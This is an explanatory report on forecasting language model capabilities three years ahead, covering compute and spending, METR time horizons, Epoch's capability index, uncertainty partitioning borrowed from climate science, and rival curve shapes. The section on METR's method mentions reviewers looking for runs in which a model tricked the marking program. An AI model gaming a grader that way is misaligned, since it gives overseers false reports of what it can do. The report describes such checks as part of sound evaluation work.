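# Three-year forecasts of language model capabilities: where the uncertainty comes from and how to separate it

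## What a three-year projection contains and the kinds of uncertainty in it

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from very large amounts of text how to continue a piece of text. People use these models to answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks with little supervision. A three-year projection made in December 2026, for example, is an estimate of what the best models will be able to do around the end of 2029.

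The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 100 experts helped to guide, presents four paths to 2030 as plausible: progress stalls, slows, continues at its recent pace, or accelerates. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development drew up these paths, and each has several possible causes. Progress could stall, for example, because larger training runs bring diminishing returns, chips run short, investors withdraw, or nobody finds a better algorithm. Forecasters need a separate estimate for each source of uncertainty to tell which of these causes to watch and how much the range of outcomes would narrow if one were ruled out.

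### How developers build and test a model

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text. The training procedure compares each prediction with the text that actually followed and adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to improve later predictions. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Researchers track progress using the pretraining loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen, so a lower loss is better. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), chief science officer of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, notes that researchers can use loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, and that laboratories rarely share such data.

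Loss does not measure the effect of the reinforcement learning stage that comes next, in which the model attempts tasks, such as solving a mathematics problem or writing software, and receives a reward when the result is good. Much of the recent improvement comes from this stage and from inference compute, the computation a finished model uses to answer a question or carry out a task. Models that write out intermediate steps before answering use more inference compute and do better on hard problems. The same model can therefore score quite differently depending on how much computation its user pays for.

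Those scores come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for marking the answers. GPQA Diamond, one of the better known, consists of PhD-level science questions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review that language models largely drafted under human direction, reports that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release. The top scores are then too high for the benchmark to distinguish between strong models. Two years is shorter than the period the forecast covers, which is one reason forecasters often project a time horizon (the length of task a model can complete) or a capability index (one score estimated from many benchmarks) instead.

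Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. By 2025 the largest training runs had probably passed 10^26 FLOP. Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability developers get from a given amount of training compute, relative to an earlier date. If a developer can match last year's model with a third of the compute, efficiency has tripled. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency.

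### The chain from money to useful work

Every three-year projection depends on a chain of causes, even if its author doesn't write it down. Money buys chips and data centers, which supply training compute. Training compute and algorithms together determine effective compute. More effective compute raises benchmark scores, and higher scores are supposed to mean more useful work.

The research institute Epoch AI published a compact version of the first half in 2023. It estimated that the year's largest training run cost $61 million and that hardware delivered about 4 × 10^17 operations per dollar, for a total of roughly 2.4 × 10^25 operations. It then multiplied these physical operations by a factor for better algorithms to get effective compute. Because nobody knows the growth rates, the simulation drew each of them at random from a range, projected effective compute forward, and repeated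 this many times. Epoch used the share of runs in which effective compute passed a chosen threshold by a given year as the probability that AI would be able to transform the economy by that year. It warned that the result showed what extrapolation implies and was not its authors' overall view. Epoch based the growth rates largely on past trends and did not try to explain why investors would keep paying.

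The link from effective compute to scores rests on scaling laws, which are observed relationships between a model's size, its compute and its performance. A tenfold increase in training compute has tended to bring a predictable improvement, and according to Bengio and colleagues the pattern has held while model size grew a millionfold. It could still break at untested scales. It also predicts particular skills poorly. For example, models improved abruptly at adding large numbers once users prompted them to work step by step.

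Scores are an imperfect guide to useful work. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which an AI agent produced working code, but people had to put considerable effort into fixing its documentation, formatting and quality before a real project could use it. Even a model that does the work well may not be adopted for years, so Sarma and colleagues treat capability and deployment separately. Useful work also feeds back into capability, because it brings in revenue that pays for more chips, and AI that helps with AI research can speed up algorithmic progress.

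### Why growth belongs on a logarithmic scale

Bengio and colleagues estimate that training compute for the most compute-intensive models grows about fivefold a year. Over three years, that multiplies compute by 5 × 5 × 5 = 125. If the true rate is fourfold, the result is 64. A 20% lower annual factor therefore reduces the three-year multiple by almost half.

The same error is easier to handle on a logarithmic scale, which counts in tenfold steps, or orders of magnitude. Fivefold annual growth is 0.70 of a step each year and 2.10 over three years, while fourfold growth is 0.60 and 1.81. Each year adds the same amount of growth and the same amount of error. Multiplications along the chain become additions, so a forecaster can compare an error in spending with an error in algorithms in the same unit. The logarithmic scale also suits scaling laws, in which each tenfold increase in compute has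 a roughly regular effect.

The study that Bengio and colleagues rely on estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about threefold a year, but it does not rule out rates from twofold to sixfold. If compute grows fivefold a year throughout, these rates would affect the end of the forecast as follows.

| Growth in algorithmic efficiency per year | Growth in effective compute per year | Growth over three years | Orders of magnitude |
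|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 10× | 1,000× | 3.0 |
| 3× | 15× | 3,375× | 3.5 |
| 6× | 30× | 27,000× | 4.4 |

A mistake about the starting point does not grow with the length of the forecast, unlike a mistake about the growth rate. Suppose today's largest training run used half as much compute as outsiders believe. The projection is then too high by a factor of two, or 0.30 orders of magnitude, in every later year. Assuming fivefold annual growth when the true rate is fourfold makes the projection too high by 0.10 orders of magnitude after one year, 0.29 after three and 0.48 after five. In this example, the two errors are about equal after three years.

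An error in dates can distort a projection as much as an error in growth rates. Bengio and colleagues say training compute will grow 125-fold by 2030 in one place and roughly 3,000-fold in another. These figures match three and five years of fivefold annual growth, so they seem to differ in the number of years counted rather than in the expected growth rate.

### Four kinds of uncertainty

The outcome depends partly on decisions that people have not yet made. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate where the US sites stand* reports that OpenAI pulled out of an expansion of its data centre site at Abilene, and that the town of Lordstown, where another site is being built, has banned future data centres. Laboratories might also hold back on purpose. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that they adopt common limits, based partly on pretraining loss, and cross each one only when they can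 understand and monitor their models well enough. No measurement made today can establish whether they will do so. A forecaster can assign a probability to such a decision or give a separate projection for each choice.

Other facts are already settled, but outsiders don't know them. In December 2026 Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10^26 operations, and that public estimates had typically been too high. On LessWrong, backslashN (2026) added in *backslashN's Shortform* that the figure includes the reinforcement learning stage. A commenter replied that "most" is compatible with the largest models having used more. Anyone who relied on the inflated estimates would have had the wrong starting point and would also have attributed to compute some of the gain that came from better algorithms.

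Outsiders can estimate some of what laboratories don't disclose. Epoch AI uses satellite images and permits to estimate when data centres open, assuming by default that operation begins 150 days after the roof is finished. Its estimates of cooling capacity can be too high or too low by a factor of two. It is harder to find out what happens inside the buildings. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that laboratories publish, among other things, how they allocate compute and how much of their research is done by AI.

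Future discoveries are a different source of uncertainty from undisclosed facts, because nobody knows them yet. For about a decade, most gains came from larger training runs. Then researchers found that they could get further by training models to reason in explicit steps and letting them work for longer. A projection based only on the growth of pretraining would have missed this. Whether something counts as a discovery or an undisclosed fact depends on who is forecasting. If one laboratory has found a method and kept it secret, its own staff already know about it, but it will look like a discovery to everyone else when it appears.

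The last kind of uncertainty is measurement error. In Epoch AI's capability index, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 144.6 in March 2025, with an interval from 142.6 to 147.3, and OpenAI's o3 scored 147.1 in April, with an interval from 145.3 to 148.5. The intervals overlap, so the apparent advance is uncertain. Random error of this sort shrinks as models and tests accumulate, but a bias shared across models does not, such as the bias that arises when many developers have trained on a benchmark's own questions.

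One published range can mix several kinds of uncertainty. The twofold-to-sixfold range for algorithmic efficiency reflects how poorly researchers can measure past progress. Future discoveries might push the rate outside that range, and better data on the past might narrow it without making those discoveries easier to predict.

### The precedent in climate science

Climate researchers faced a similar problem and found a simple way to separate the sources of uncertainty. In *The Potential to Narrow Uncertainty in Regional Climate Predictions*, Hawkins and Sutton (2009) fitted a smooth curve to each of 45 temperature projections, which came from 15 climate models run under three scenarios for future emissions. The variation around the curves is internal variability, the natural fluctuation that would occur even if emissions didn't change. The disagreement between models under the same emissions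 is model uncertainty, and the differences between the average results for each scenario are scenario uncertainty. Hawkins and Sutton expressed each component as a variance and added them up, so that each accounts for a share of the total.

Each source's share of the uncertainty changes with the length of the forecast. For the coming decade, internal variability makes up 40–60% of the total in most regions. By the fourth decade, model uncertainty dominates almost everywhere, and by the ninth, the emissions scenario dominates over much of the globe. Natural fluctuations stay about the same size, while the models' projections diverge and the scenarios, nearly identical at first, take decades to separate.

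Lehner, Deser and colleagues (2020), in *Partitioning climate projection uncertainty with multiple large ensembles and CMIP5/6*, tested the method with seven climate models, each run between 16 and 100 times from slightly different starting conditions. This let them measure internal variability directly instead of inferring it from a fitted curve. The sequence held for global temperature. They put the original method's potential bias below 20% at that scale, but found it could reach 50% for smaller regions. They also note that adding the components is an approximation, because the sources interact, and that the average over scenarios is not a best estimate, because nobody has assigned the scenarios probabilities.

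Much of this carries over to AI. Undecided investments and limits correspond to emissions scenarios, and competing accounts of how compute turns into scores correspond to competing climate models. Measurement error resembles internal variability because it matters most over short spans, when growth is small by comparison. Unpublished facts are like the state of the ocean at the start of a climate forecast. Hawkins and Sutton cite work in which using observations of the ocean's state halved the error variance for the first decade, and they assume that the benefit is gone after twenty years.

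Hawkins and Sutton's method doesn't account well for discoveries in AI, because it was designed for climate forecasts, where the underlying physics stays the same throughout the forecast. There are also no 15 well-developed simulators of AI progress to compare, so a forecaster has to supply many of the ranges from limited data and judgement. Hawkins and Sutton acknowledge that their method measures how far predictions are from one another, which may differ from how far they are from the truth. Models that share a mistake can agree closely and still all be wrong.

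### Why three years is an awkward length

A three-year forecast falls between one for the next few months, which can rely on models that already exist inside the laboratories, and one for the next ten years, when almost everything is uncertain. Epoch AI's list of record-setting models has nine entries between the end of March 2025 and early March 2026. Some are variants of one another, such as GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro, but at a similar pace laboratories will release several new generations before the end of 2029, and each could introduce a new method.

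Data centers are built more slowly. Among the large sites that Epoch tracks, the time from construction to operation ranges from just over a year to about 3.6 years, according to GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026). To open by December 2029, a slow project must have started by the spring of 2026, but a fast one could start as late as the autumn of 2028. Some of the data centers that will supply compute at the end of the forecast are therefore already visible from the air. *Datacenters 2027* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel, 2026) counts more than 24 gigawatts in an advanced stage of construction for delivery in 2027. Their firm sells this data, and its forecast is disputed even for the coming year. They report that the investor Brad Gerstner expects about 25 gigawatts to be built, while they had forecast 43.

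Decisions also take effect much sooner than in climate projections, where the choice of emissions scenario hardly matters for the first thirty years. A company that starts building a data center in 2027 can have chips running well before the end of 2029, and a laboratory that accepts a limit on training can change its plans at once.

A forecaster begins by choosing a quantity, measuring it and fitting its trend, then projects compute and separates the contribution of algorithms from it. The forecaster then considers influences that a fitted trend may miss: undiscovered methods, a shortage of data, and AI that speeds up AI research. These steps should come before converting scores into performance on real work, combining the estimates and working out how much of the spread each source accounts for. The last step is to run the same method on past periods whose outcome is known, because even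 a careful division of the spread cannot reveal an error that all the estimates share.

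## Choosing what to forecast, measuring it and fitting a trend

A quantity suits a three-year forecast only if it can keep rising until the end of 2029 and outsiders have enough past measurements of it to fit a trend. Forecasters mostly choose among the score on a single benchmark, the time horizon and a capability index.

### Single benchmarks

The score on one benchmark is the easiest quantity to understand, but benchmarks soon saturate. A score usually stays near the bottom for a while, climbs quickly and then flattens as it nears 100%. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from each end of the scale. GPT-1 and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 was much stronger. OpenAI's later models o1 and o3 would both answer nearly every question correctly on WinoGrande, an old test of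 common sense.

An analyst can stretch the top of the scale by using log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. A rise from 50% to 90% then counts as 2.2 units and a rise from 90% to 99% as 2.4. This helps only for a short time, because in a set of 200 questions, 98% and 99% differ by two questions, and two mistakes in the answer key are enough to hide that difference. A single benchmark can still work for a narrow question about the coming year, such as whether any model will pass 80% on a test where the record is now 40%.

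### How METR computes a time horizon

The time horizon has no built-in maximum. It comes from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) by METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. The measure fits the observation that AI agents seem to struggle more with stringing many actions together than with the individual steps.

METR measures a task's length by how long a skilled person takes to do it. The January 2026 version of its task set has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity (METR, *Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026). Each comes with written instructions and a program that marks the result. METR pays professionals to do the tasks as fast as they can and takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so if one person needs 30 minutes and another needs 120, the task counts as 60 minutes long. A task typically has about four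 human attempts, according to Nguyen and Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026). For 29% of the tasks, METR has no valid timing and uses an expert's estimate instead.

METR then runs each model six times on every task. The model works inside a scaffold, which is software that gives it tools and returns the results. Reviewers check that the model had enough computation to finish and look for runs in which it tricked the marking program.

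The final step turns these successes and failures into a smooth curve of success against task length, using logistic regression:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

Here p is the probability that the model succeeds and t is the human time in minutes. A more capable model has a higher α, and the log-odds of success fall by β each time the task length doubles. At 50% the left side is zero, so log₂(t) = α/β. At 80% the left side is 1.39, so log₂(t) = (α − 1.39)/β. For a made-up model with α = 4.2 and β = 0.6, the 50% horizon is 2^7 = 128 minutes and the 80% horizon is about 26 minutes.

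METR plots the horizons against the models' release dates. It does not use those dates to estimate the horizons, so the regular growth in the plot is an empirical finding.

The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an AI can do, though people often misread it as the time an AI can work on its own. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than a person would. Success also varies between tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that a model has an even chance on each two-hour task. METR's estimates page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. GPT-5 always succeeds on about a third of the tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, always fails on another third and has mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people who are new to the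 project, and someone who already knows the code would often be faster.

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes a human makes the task harder for an AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian allowed the relationship to curve, which predicted held-out results better, and found that difficulty for the models hardly increases with task length between 2 and 30 minutes. A model that progresses from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks has therefore improved much less than one that progresses from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

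The time horizon is also specific to the tasks used to measure it. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applied METR's method to a collection of mathematical programming puzzles and concluded that each horizon summarizes one benchmark and depends on the human comparison group and the kind of task. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all paid work. A forecast of "the time horizon" should therefore name the task set, its version and the success rate.

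### How Epoch's index combines many benchmarks

A capability index puts models on one scale even when nobody has run them on the same tests. The model behind Epoch's index, which Ho and colleagues developed, assumes that

score = σ(slope × (ability − difficulty)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x).

Each AI model has a single ability value, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope. When ability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50%. On a benchmark with a slope of 2, a model whose ability is 0.55 above the difficulty would score 75%, and one 1.1 above it would score 90%. The slope is steep when a benchmark's questions are about equally hard, because a small increase in ability then takes models from failing most of them to solving most of them.

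Ho and colleagues fitted this formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, finding the abilities, difficulties and slopes that bring the predicted scores closest to the real ones. The data alone do not determine the scale, because adding the same number to every ability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, as does doubling them all and halving the slopes. The researchers therefore fixed WinoGrande's difficulty at 0 and its slope at 1. Older models can be compared with one another through easy benchmarks, newer models through hard ones, and the two groups through models that have scores on both kinds.

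On this scale, GPT-4 scored 1.60, GPT-4.5 scored 2.09 and GPT-5 scored 2.65. The best available model improved by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 0.67. These units mean little on their own, so Ho and colleagues related them to METR's time horizons and found that the horizon in minutes is roughly exp(3.69 × score − 4.58). That gives about 180 minutes for GPT-5, while METR measured 138 with its first set of tasks and 214 with its second. The index explains 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon, compared with a median of 62% for the 18 single benchmarks that had enough data to compare.

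Ho and colleagues extended the trend by three years and forecast an ability of about 4.4 in October 2028 and a horizon of 17 weeks, with an interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. "Weeks" can be misread here, because it could mean calendar weeks or working weeks. The conversion formula turns an ability of 4.4 into about 1,900 hours, which is 11 weeks around the clock but 48 working weeks of 40 hours.

One number per model also hides specialisation. Claude models do better on the coding test SWE-bench Verified than their ability predicts and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. If laboratories shift effort towards work that the 38 benchmarks don't measure, the index can rise more slowly while the models keep improving.

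### How precisely anyone can measure today's best models

Horizons are hardest to measure for the models that matter most to a forecast. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that interval is 12 times the bottom, or 3.6 doublings, which is more than a year of progress if horizons double every four months.

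The interval reaches much further up than down because of saturation, meaning that too few tasks were left that the model fails to show where it starts to fail. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the 19 software tasks of more than eight hours in the data at least some of the time. METR had already doubled the number of tasks of eight hours or more, to 31, but it had human timings for only five of them. For Claude Opus 4.5, the larger set had lowered the upper end of the interval from 4.4 to 2.3 times the central estimate. For Opus 4.6, the next version, the upper end rose to 5.5 times the central estimate. In May 2026 METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that set of tasks.

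Changing the tasks also changes the estimates for older models. When METR went from version 1.0 to 1.1, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, while that of the November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. Changing only the software around the models had a smaller effect. On the same tasks, switching from METR's old system to the new one lowered o3's horizon from 94 minutes to 78 and raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 122 to 164.

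METR's update of 20 November 2026 added longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concludes that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks of about one working week and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Some of the new tasks call for judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff found useful, and in another, models rated philosophical arguments less well than people did (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). METR can measure longer horizons by adding longer tasks, but marking such work takes expert time and leaves more room for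 disagreement.

The index is more precise. Epoch AI gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, a score of 154.0 on the current scale, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4. Scores have recently risen by about 15 points a year, so the interval covers between five and six months of progress. The index draws on many more tests, and its maintainers can add a harder one when an old one saturates. However, Ho and colleagues think the fit overestimates the difficulty of new benchmarks, because most models have scored close to zero on them.

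### What the public record can support

*Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) audits 62 selected AI systems up to 12 August 2026 to check whether the published data are good enough for the forecasts people build on them. Predicting the METR horizon from training compute requires systems with figures for both, and Costa found seven. Which figure is missing depends largely on whether a system's weights are downloadable. All 35 systems with downloadable weights have a compute estimate but no METR horizon. Of the 27 closed systems, 26 have a horizon, but 19 lack a compute estimate, including every closed system in the sample from 2026. A trend fitted to the seven systems with both figures therefore mostly reflects what laboratories disclosed in earlier years.

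Costa also compared the two versions of METR's measure on seven systems that have both. If version 1.1 multiplied every horizon by the same factor, the slope on a logarithmic scale would be 1, and a forecaster could join the two series after one correction. The slope was 1.206, with a 95% interval from 1.021 to 1.390, so tenfold growth on the old version corresponds to about sixteenfold growth on the new one. METR's own figures also show faster growth on the new version, with the doubling time for models since 2023 falling from 165 days to 131 when it changed the tasks. But seven systems are very few, and Costa calculates that it would take about 31 to reliably detect a slope that differs from 1 by 10%. A series that runs from version 1.1 into the November 2026 tasks will need the same kind of comparison.

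The record also depends heavily on one organisation. Of the 71 quantitative results in the audit, 52 (73%) came from METR's version 1.1. These results share tasks, human timings and a curve fit, so they can all be wrong in the same direction. Costa does not fault METR for this, and points out that its detailed documentation made the audit possible. The record lacks a second long-running programme to compare with METR's.

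For a forecast made in December 2026, it is therefore better to fit the trend to the index, which has more data at the top end and a wider range of sources. The time horizon is better for explaining the result, as long as the forecaster includes the error from converting between the two. Forecasting with both is a useful but weak check, because both rely heavily on coding and mathematics.

### What a doubling time implies over 36 months

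Analysts usually keep only the models that set a record when they came out, then fit a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against release date. If the horizon doubles every d months, it grows by a factor of 2^(36/d) in three years. The last column of the table starts from a horizon of 40 hours, the working week reported for GPT-6 Astra, and counts 2,000 hours as a working year.

| Doubling time | Doublings in 36 months | Growth | Orders of magnitude | Horizon from a 40-hour start |
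|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 5.1 | 35× | 1.5 | 0.7 working years |
| 4 months | 9.0 | 512× | 2.7 | 10 working years |
| 3.5 months | 10.3 | about 1,250× | 3.1 | 25 working years |

Shortening the doubling time from 4 months to 3.5 multiplies the three-year forecast by 2.4. METR rounds its long-run doubling time of 196 days to seven months, which lowers the growth factor over three years from 48 to 35. Ho and colleagues say in their text that the index trend corresponds to a doubling time of around 5 months, but calculate it as 4 in a footnote. Over three years, a 5-month doubling time gives a factor of 147 and a 4-month one gives 512.

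Each doubling time in the table has some support, depending on which models an analyst includes. With version 1.1, METR found 196 days for models since 2019, 131 days for those since 2023 and 89 days for those since 2024. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, August 2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. *METR Time Horizons* used 3.5 months for recent models but also included a scenario in which the doubling time returned to seven months by the end of 2026. The 3.6 months reported in November 2026 suggests that this has not happened.

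The meaning of a 10- or 25-year horizon is less clear. Cotra, who works at METR, points out that almost nobody can split a one-hour debugging job among several people, but teams routinely split a month-long project. In very few year-long tasks does each step depend on all the earlier ones. If AI agents could reliably do 80-hour tasks and also divide up larger projects, they might make progress on projects of any size, and their measured horizon would rise sharply without a matching gain in ability. Cotra thinks this probably won't work fully, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months. A colleague of Cotra's has suggested measuring long tasks by the calendar time a large human team would need. A forecaster who projects the horizon to the end of 2029 should treat values beyond a few months of work as an index of ability rather than as literal job lengths.

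### Rival curve shapes

A doubling time describes growth only if the trend is exponential, meaning a straight line on a logarithmic scale. In METR's original analysis of models released between 2019 and March 2025, an exponential curve fitted much better than a linear one or a hyperbolic one, which reaches infinity on a definite date.

Later data suggest a break in 2024. Epoch AI estimates that the best score on its index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and by about 15 afterwards. Growth in METR's horizon sped up by 40% around October 2024. Both changes came roughly when laboratories introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer, and began to rely more on reinforcement learning. The evidence for a break is weaker than the closeness of the two dates makes it seem. Epoch warns that index values from before 2023 are very uncertain. METR's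 horizon rose from about 5 minutes for GPT-4o in May 2024 to about an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, mostly in the range where Nguyen and Fithian found that longer tasks are hardly more difficult. Some of the acceleration in METR's series may therefore come from using task length as the scale.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested for acceleration more carefully, using four measures: its own index, the logarithm of METR's horizon, a combined mathematics score and WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine learning problems. The researchers fitted eight curves to each measure, ranging from a straight line to a hyperbola. They first fitted each curve to only the early data and checked how well it predicted the following months, then added one more AI model to the data and repeated the process. This guards against favoring a curve that fits past data well only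 because it is flexible. They also tried different ways of choosing which AI models to include, since more frequent releases can look like faster progress.

Progress had accelerated on three of the measures. Two straight lines fitted these best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. On WeirdML V2, a single straight line fitted best. That test allows only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. It also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a break would be hard to detect. The three measures that accelerated all lean towards programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works well. There is less reason to assume the faster trend for other kinds of work.

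Epoch's test could not rule out growth that keeps getting faster, because several curves of that kind predicted almost as well as the pair of lines. Growth might accelerate this way because AI now speeds up AI research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports METR's estimate that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times. The horizon data offer less support. A doubling time of 3.6 months is about 110 days, longer than the 89 days METR found in January for models since 2024. This difference doesn't establish a slowdown, because the tasks have changed since then, but it gives no evidence that the doubling time is shrinking.

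Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026) that METR's data support a plateau about as well as continued exponential growth. They fitted an S-curve to 15 record-setting models, ending with GPT-5.1 Codex Max from November 2025. On their curve, growth was fastest on 6 June 2025 and slowed afterwards. The S-curve's mean squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential.

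Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not rigorous. They judged their curve on the same 15 points they used to fit it, because there were too few to set any aside. The two fits also minimise different errors. Theirs minimises the squared error in minutes, which gives nearly all the weight to the latest models. Overestimating GPT-4's horizon of 5.4 minutes by a factor of two adds 29 to the total squared error, while missing Codex Max's 173 minutes by a tenth adds 300. An exponential that fits six years of growth well but is slightly off at the end therefore scores badly on this measure.

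Later models have moved well past this curve. An S-curve of this type levels off at twice its height at the midpoint. The best models had horizons of roughly 100 minutes around the midpoint in June 2025, so the plateau would lie between three and four hours. METR's first estimate for Opus 4.5, published in December 2025, was already higher at 289 minutes (4.8 hours), although its interval was wide enough to include the plateau. For Opus 4.6, even the lower end of the interval was above the plateau, at 5.3 hours. GPT-6 Astra's horizon of a working week is about ten times the plateau.

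Ge and colleagues also proposed a more elaborate model, in which the horizon is the product of one S-curve for basic ability and another for reasoning. In their fit, the midpoint of the reasoning curve fell in June 2026. Continued doubling every 3.6 months is evidence against this model too, but less decisively, because growth on an S-curve has only begun to slow at the midpoint. Their general argument holds even if these fits are wrong. They prove that a product of staggered S-curves can look exponential for as long as new ones keep arriving, and flattens after the last one. Extending a straight line on a logarithmic scale therefore assumes that researchers will keep finding new methods, and how likely that is needs a separate estimate. METR avoids S-curves because data from before the slowdown barely constrain the height of the plateau, so small changes in the data can shift the estimated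 height enormously.

### Errors in level, slope and shape

A projection of the horizon can be wrong about where the best models stand today, how fast they are improving, or whether that rate will last. As with compute, an error in today's level stays the same size on a logarithmic scale, while an error in the rate of improvement grows steadily. If the true path is curved, a straight-line projection diverges from it slowly at first, then faster and faster.

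An analyst can estimate the error in the level by measuring the same models again with different tasks, human timings or scaffolds. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, did this for the human timings, which METR treats as exact. Accounting for their uncertainty widened the intervals for the horizons by 14%, and including failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. A consistent error as large as the differences between individual people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, or about five months of progress at a four-month doubling time. The doubling time, however, changed by less than 10% in every variant. If every task takes people twice as long as METR estimates, for example, every horizon doubles but the slope of the trend stays the same.

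That protection fails when the error depends on the length of the task. For example, ErnestScribbler notes that if METR hired stronger people for the harder tasks, long tasks would look shorter than they are and growth would look slower. METR has not published the data needed to settle this. The slope of 1.206 between the two versions shows that a change in the tasks did alter the growth rate in that case.

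METR estimates the error in the slope by refitting the line many times with different random selections of task families, tasks and runs. For models since 2023, its 95% interval for the doubling time is 107 to 161 days, which means growth of 112 to about 1,200 times over three years. The interval holds only if growth has been steady since 2023. The estimated doubling time is 196 days since 2019 but 89 days since 2024. This gap is too large to treat as noise in a single slope, and an average would describe neither period, so the gap counts as error in the shape of the trend.

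The analyst has to fit several curves to the same data and compare their forecasts. Suppose the next doubling takes four months. If every later doubling also takes four months, the horizon grows 512-fold in three years. If each doubling takes 5% less time than the one before, it grows 3,200-fold, and if each takes 5% more, it grows 196-fold. After one year, these last two paths are still close, at 9.0-fold and 7.3-fold growth. The table shows the ratio of the high end to the low end of each range.

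| Source of error | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level: 5.3 to 66 hours | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Slope: 107 to 161 days | 2.2 | 11 | 53 |
| Shape: each doubling 5% longer or 5% shorter | 1.2 | 16 | about 48,000 |

The 5% is an assumption for illustration, while the other two ranges are METR's. For a one-year forecast, better measurement of today's models would help most. After three years the errors are of similar size, and after five the error from the trend's shape is the largest. The table's range for the level is also pessimistic, because it relies on one model. Fitting a line through many models averages out part of the random error, but none of the error from tasks they share.

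More data of the same kind will reduce uncertainty about the trend's level and slope faster than uncertainty about its shape. Epoch judged its eight curves mainly on predictions six months ahead. At that distance, the two paths in the example differ by only about 3%, far less than the error in measuring a single model. A three-year forecast therefore needs an explicit probability for each shape, based partly on evidence about compute, algorithms and the other causes of growth.

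## Projecting compute: investment, supply and deliberate limits

There is more public evidence about compute than about any other cause of AI progress. Companies report what they spend, analysts count the chips those companies buy, and data center construction is visible and takes a year or more. A forecaster can use this evidence to estimate how much computing power will exist at the end of 2029, but there is much less evidence about how much of it will go into training the best models.

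### From dollars to operations

The projection starts with spending. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent more than $210 billion on capital projects in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. They plan to spend $720–740 billion over the whole year, and Fitzgerald thinks a trillion is likely in 2027. TrendForce also counts Oracle and four Chinese companies. It expects the nine to spend $957 billion in 2026, up 106%, and more than $1.5 trillion in 2027, up 60%, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*.

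We can convert this money into electrical capacity, the usual measure of a data center's size, by dividing it by the cost per gigawatt. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) estimates that a one-gigawatt AI campus costs about $41 billion, about two-thirds of which goes on chips and other computing equipment. At this price, $1.5 trillion buys 37 gigawatts. If the nine companies bought only the equipment and rented every building, the same money would equip 55 gigawatts. Spending figures alone therefore can't settle the dispute over 2027. The investor Brad Gerstner expects about 25 gigawatts, while Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues have raised their forecast to more than 50.

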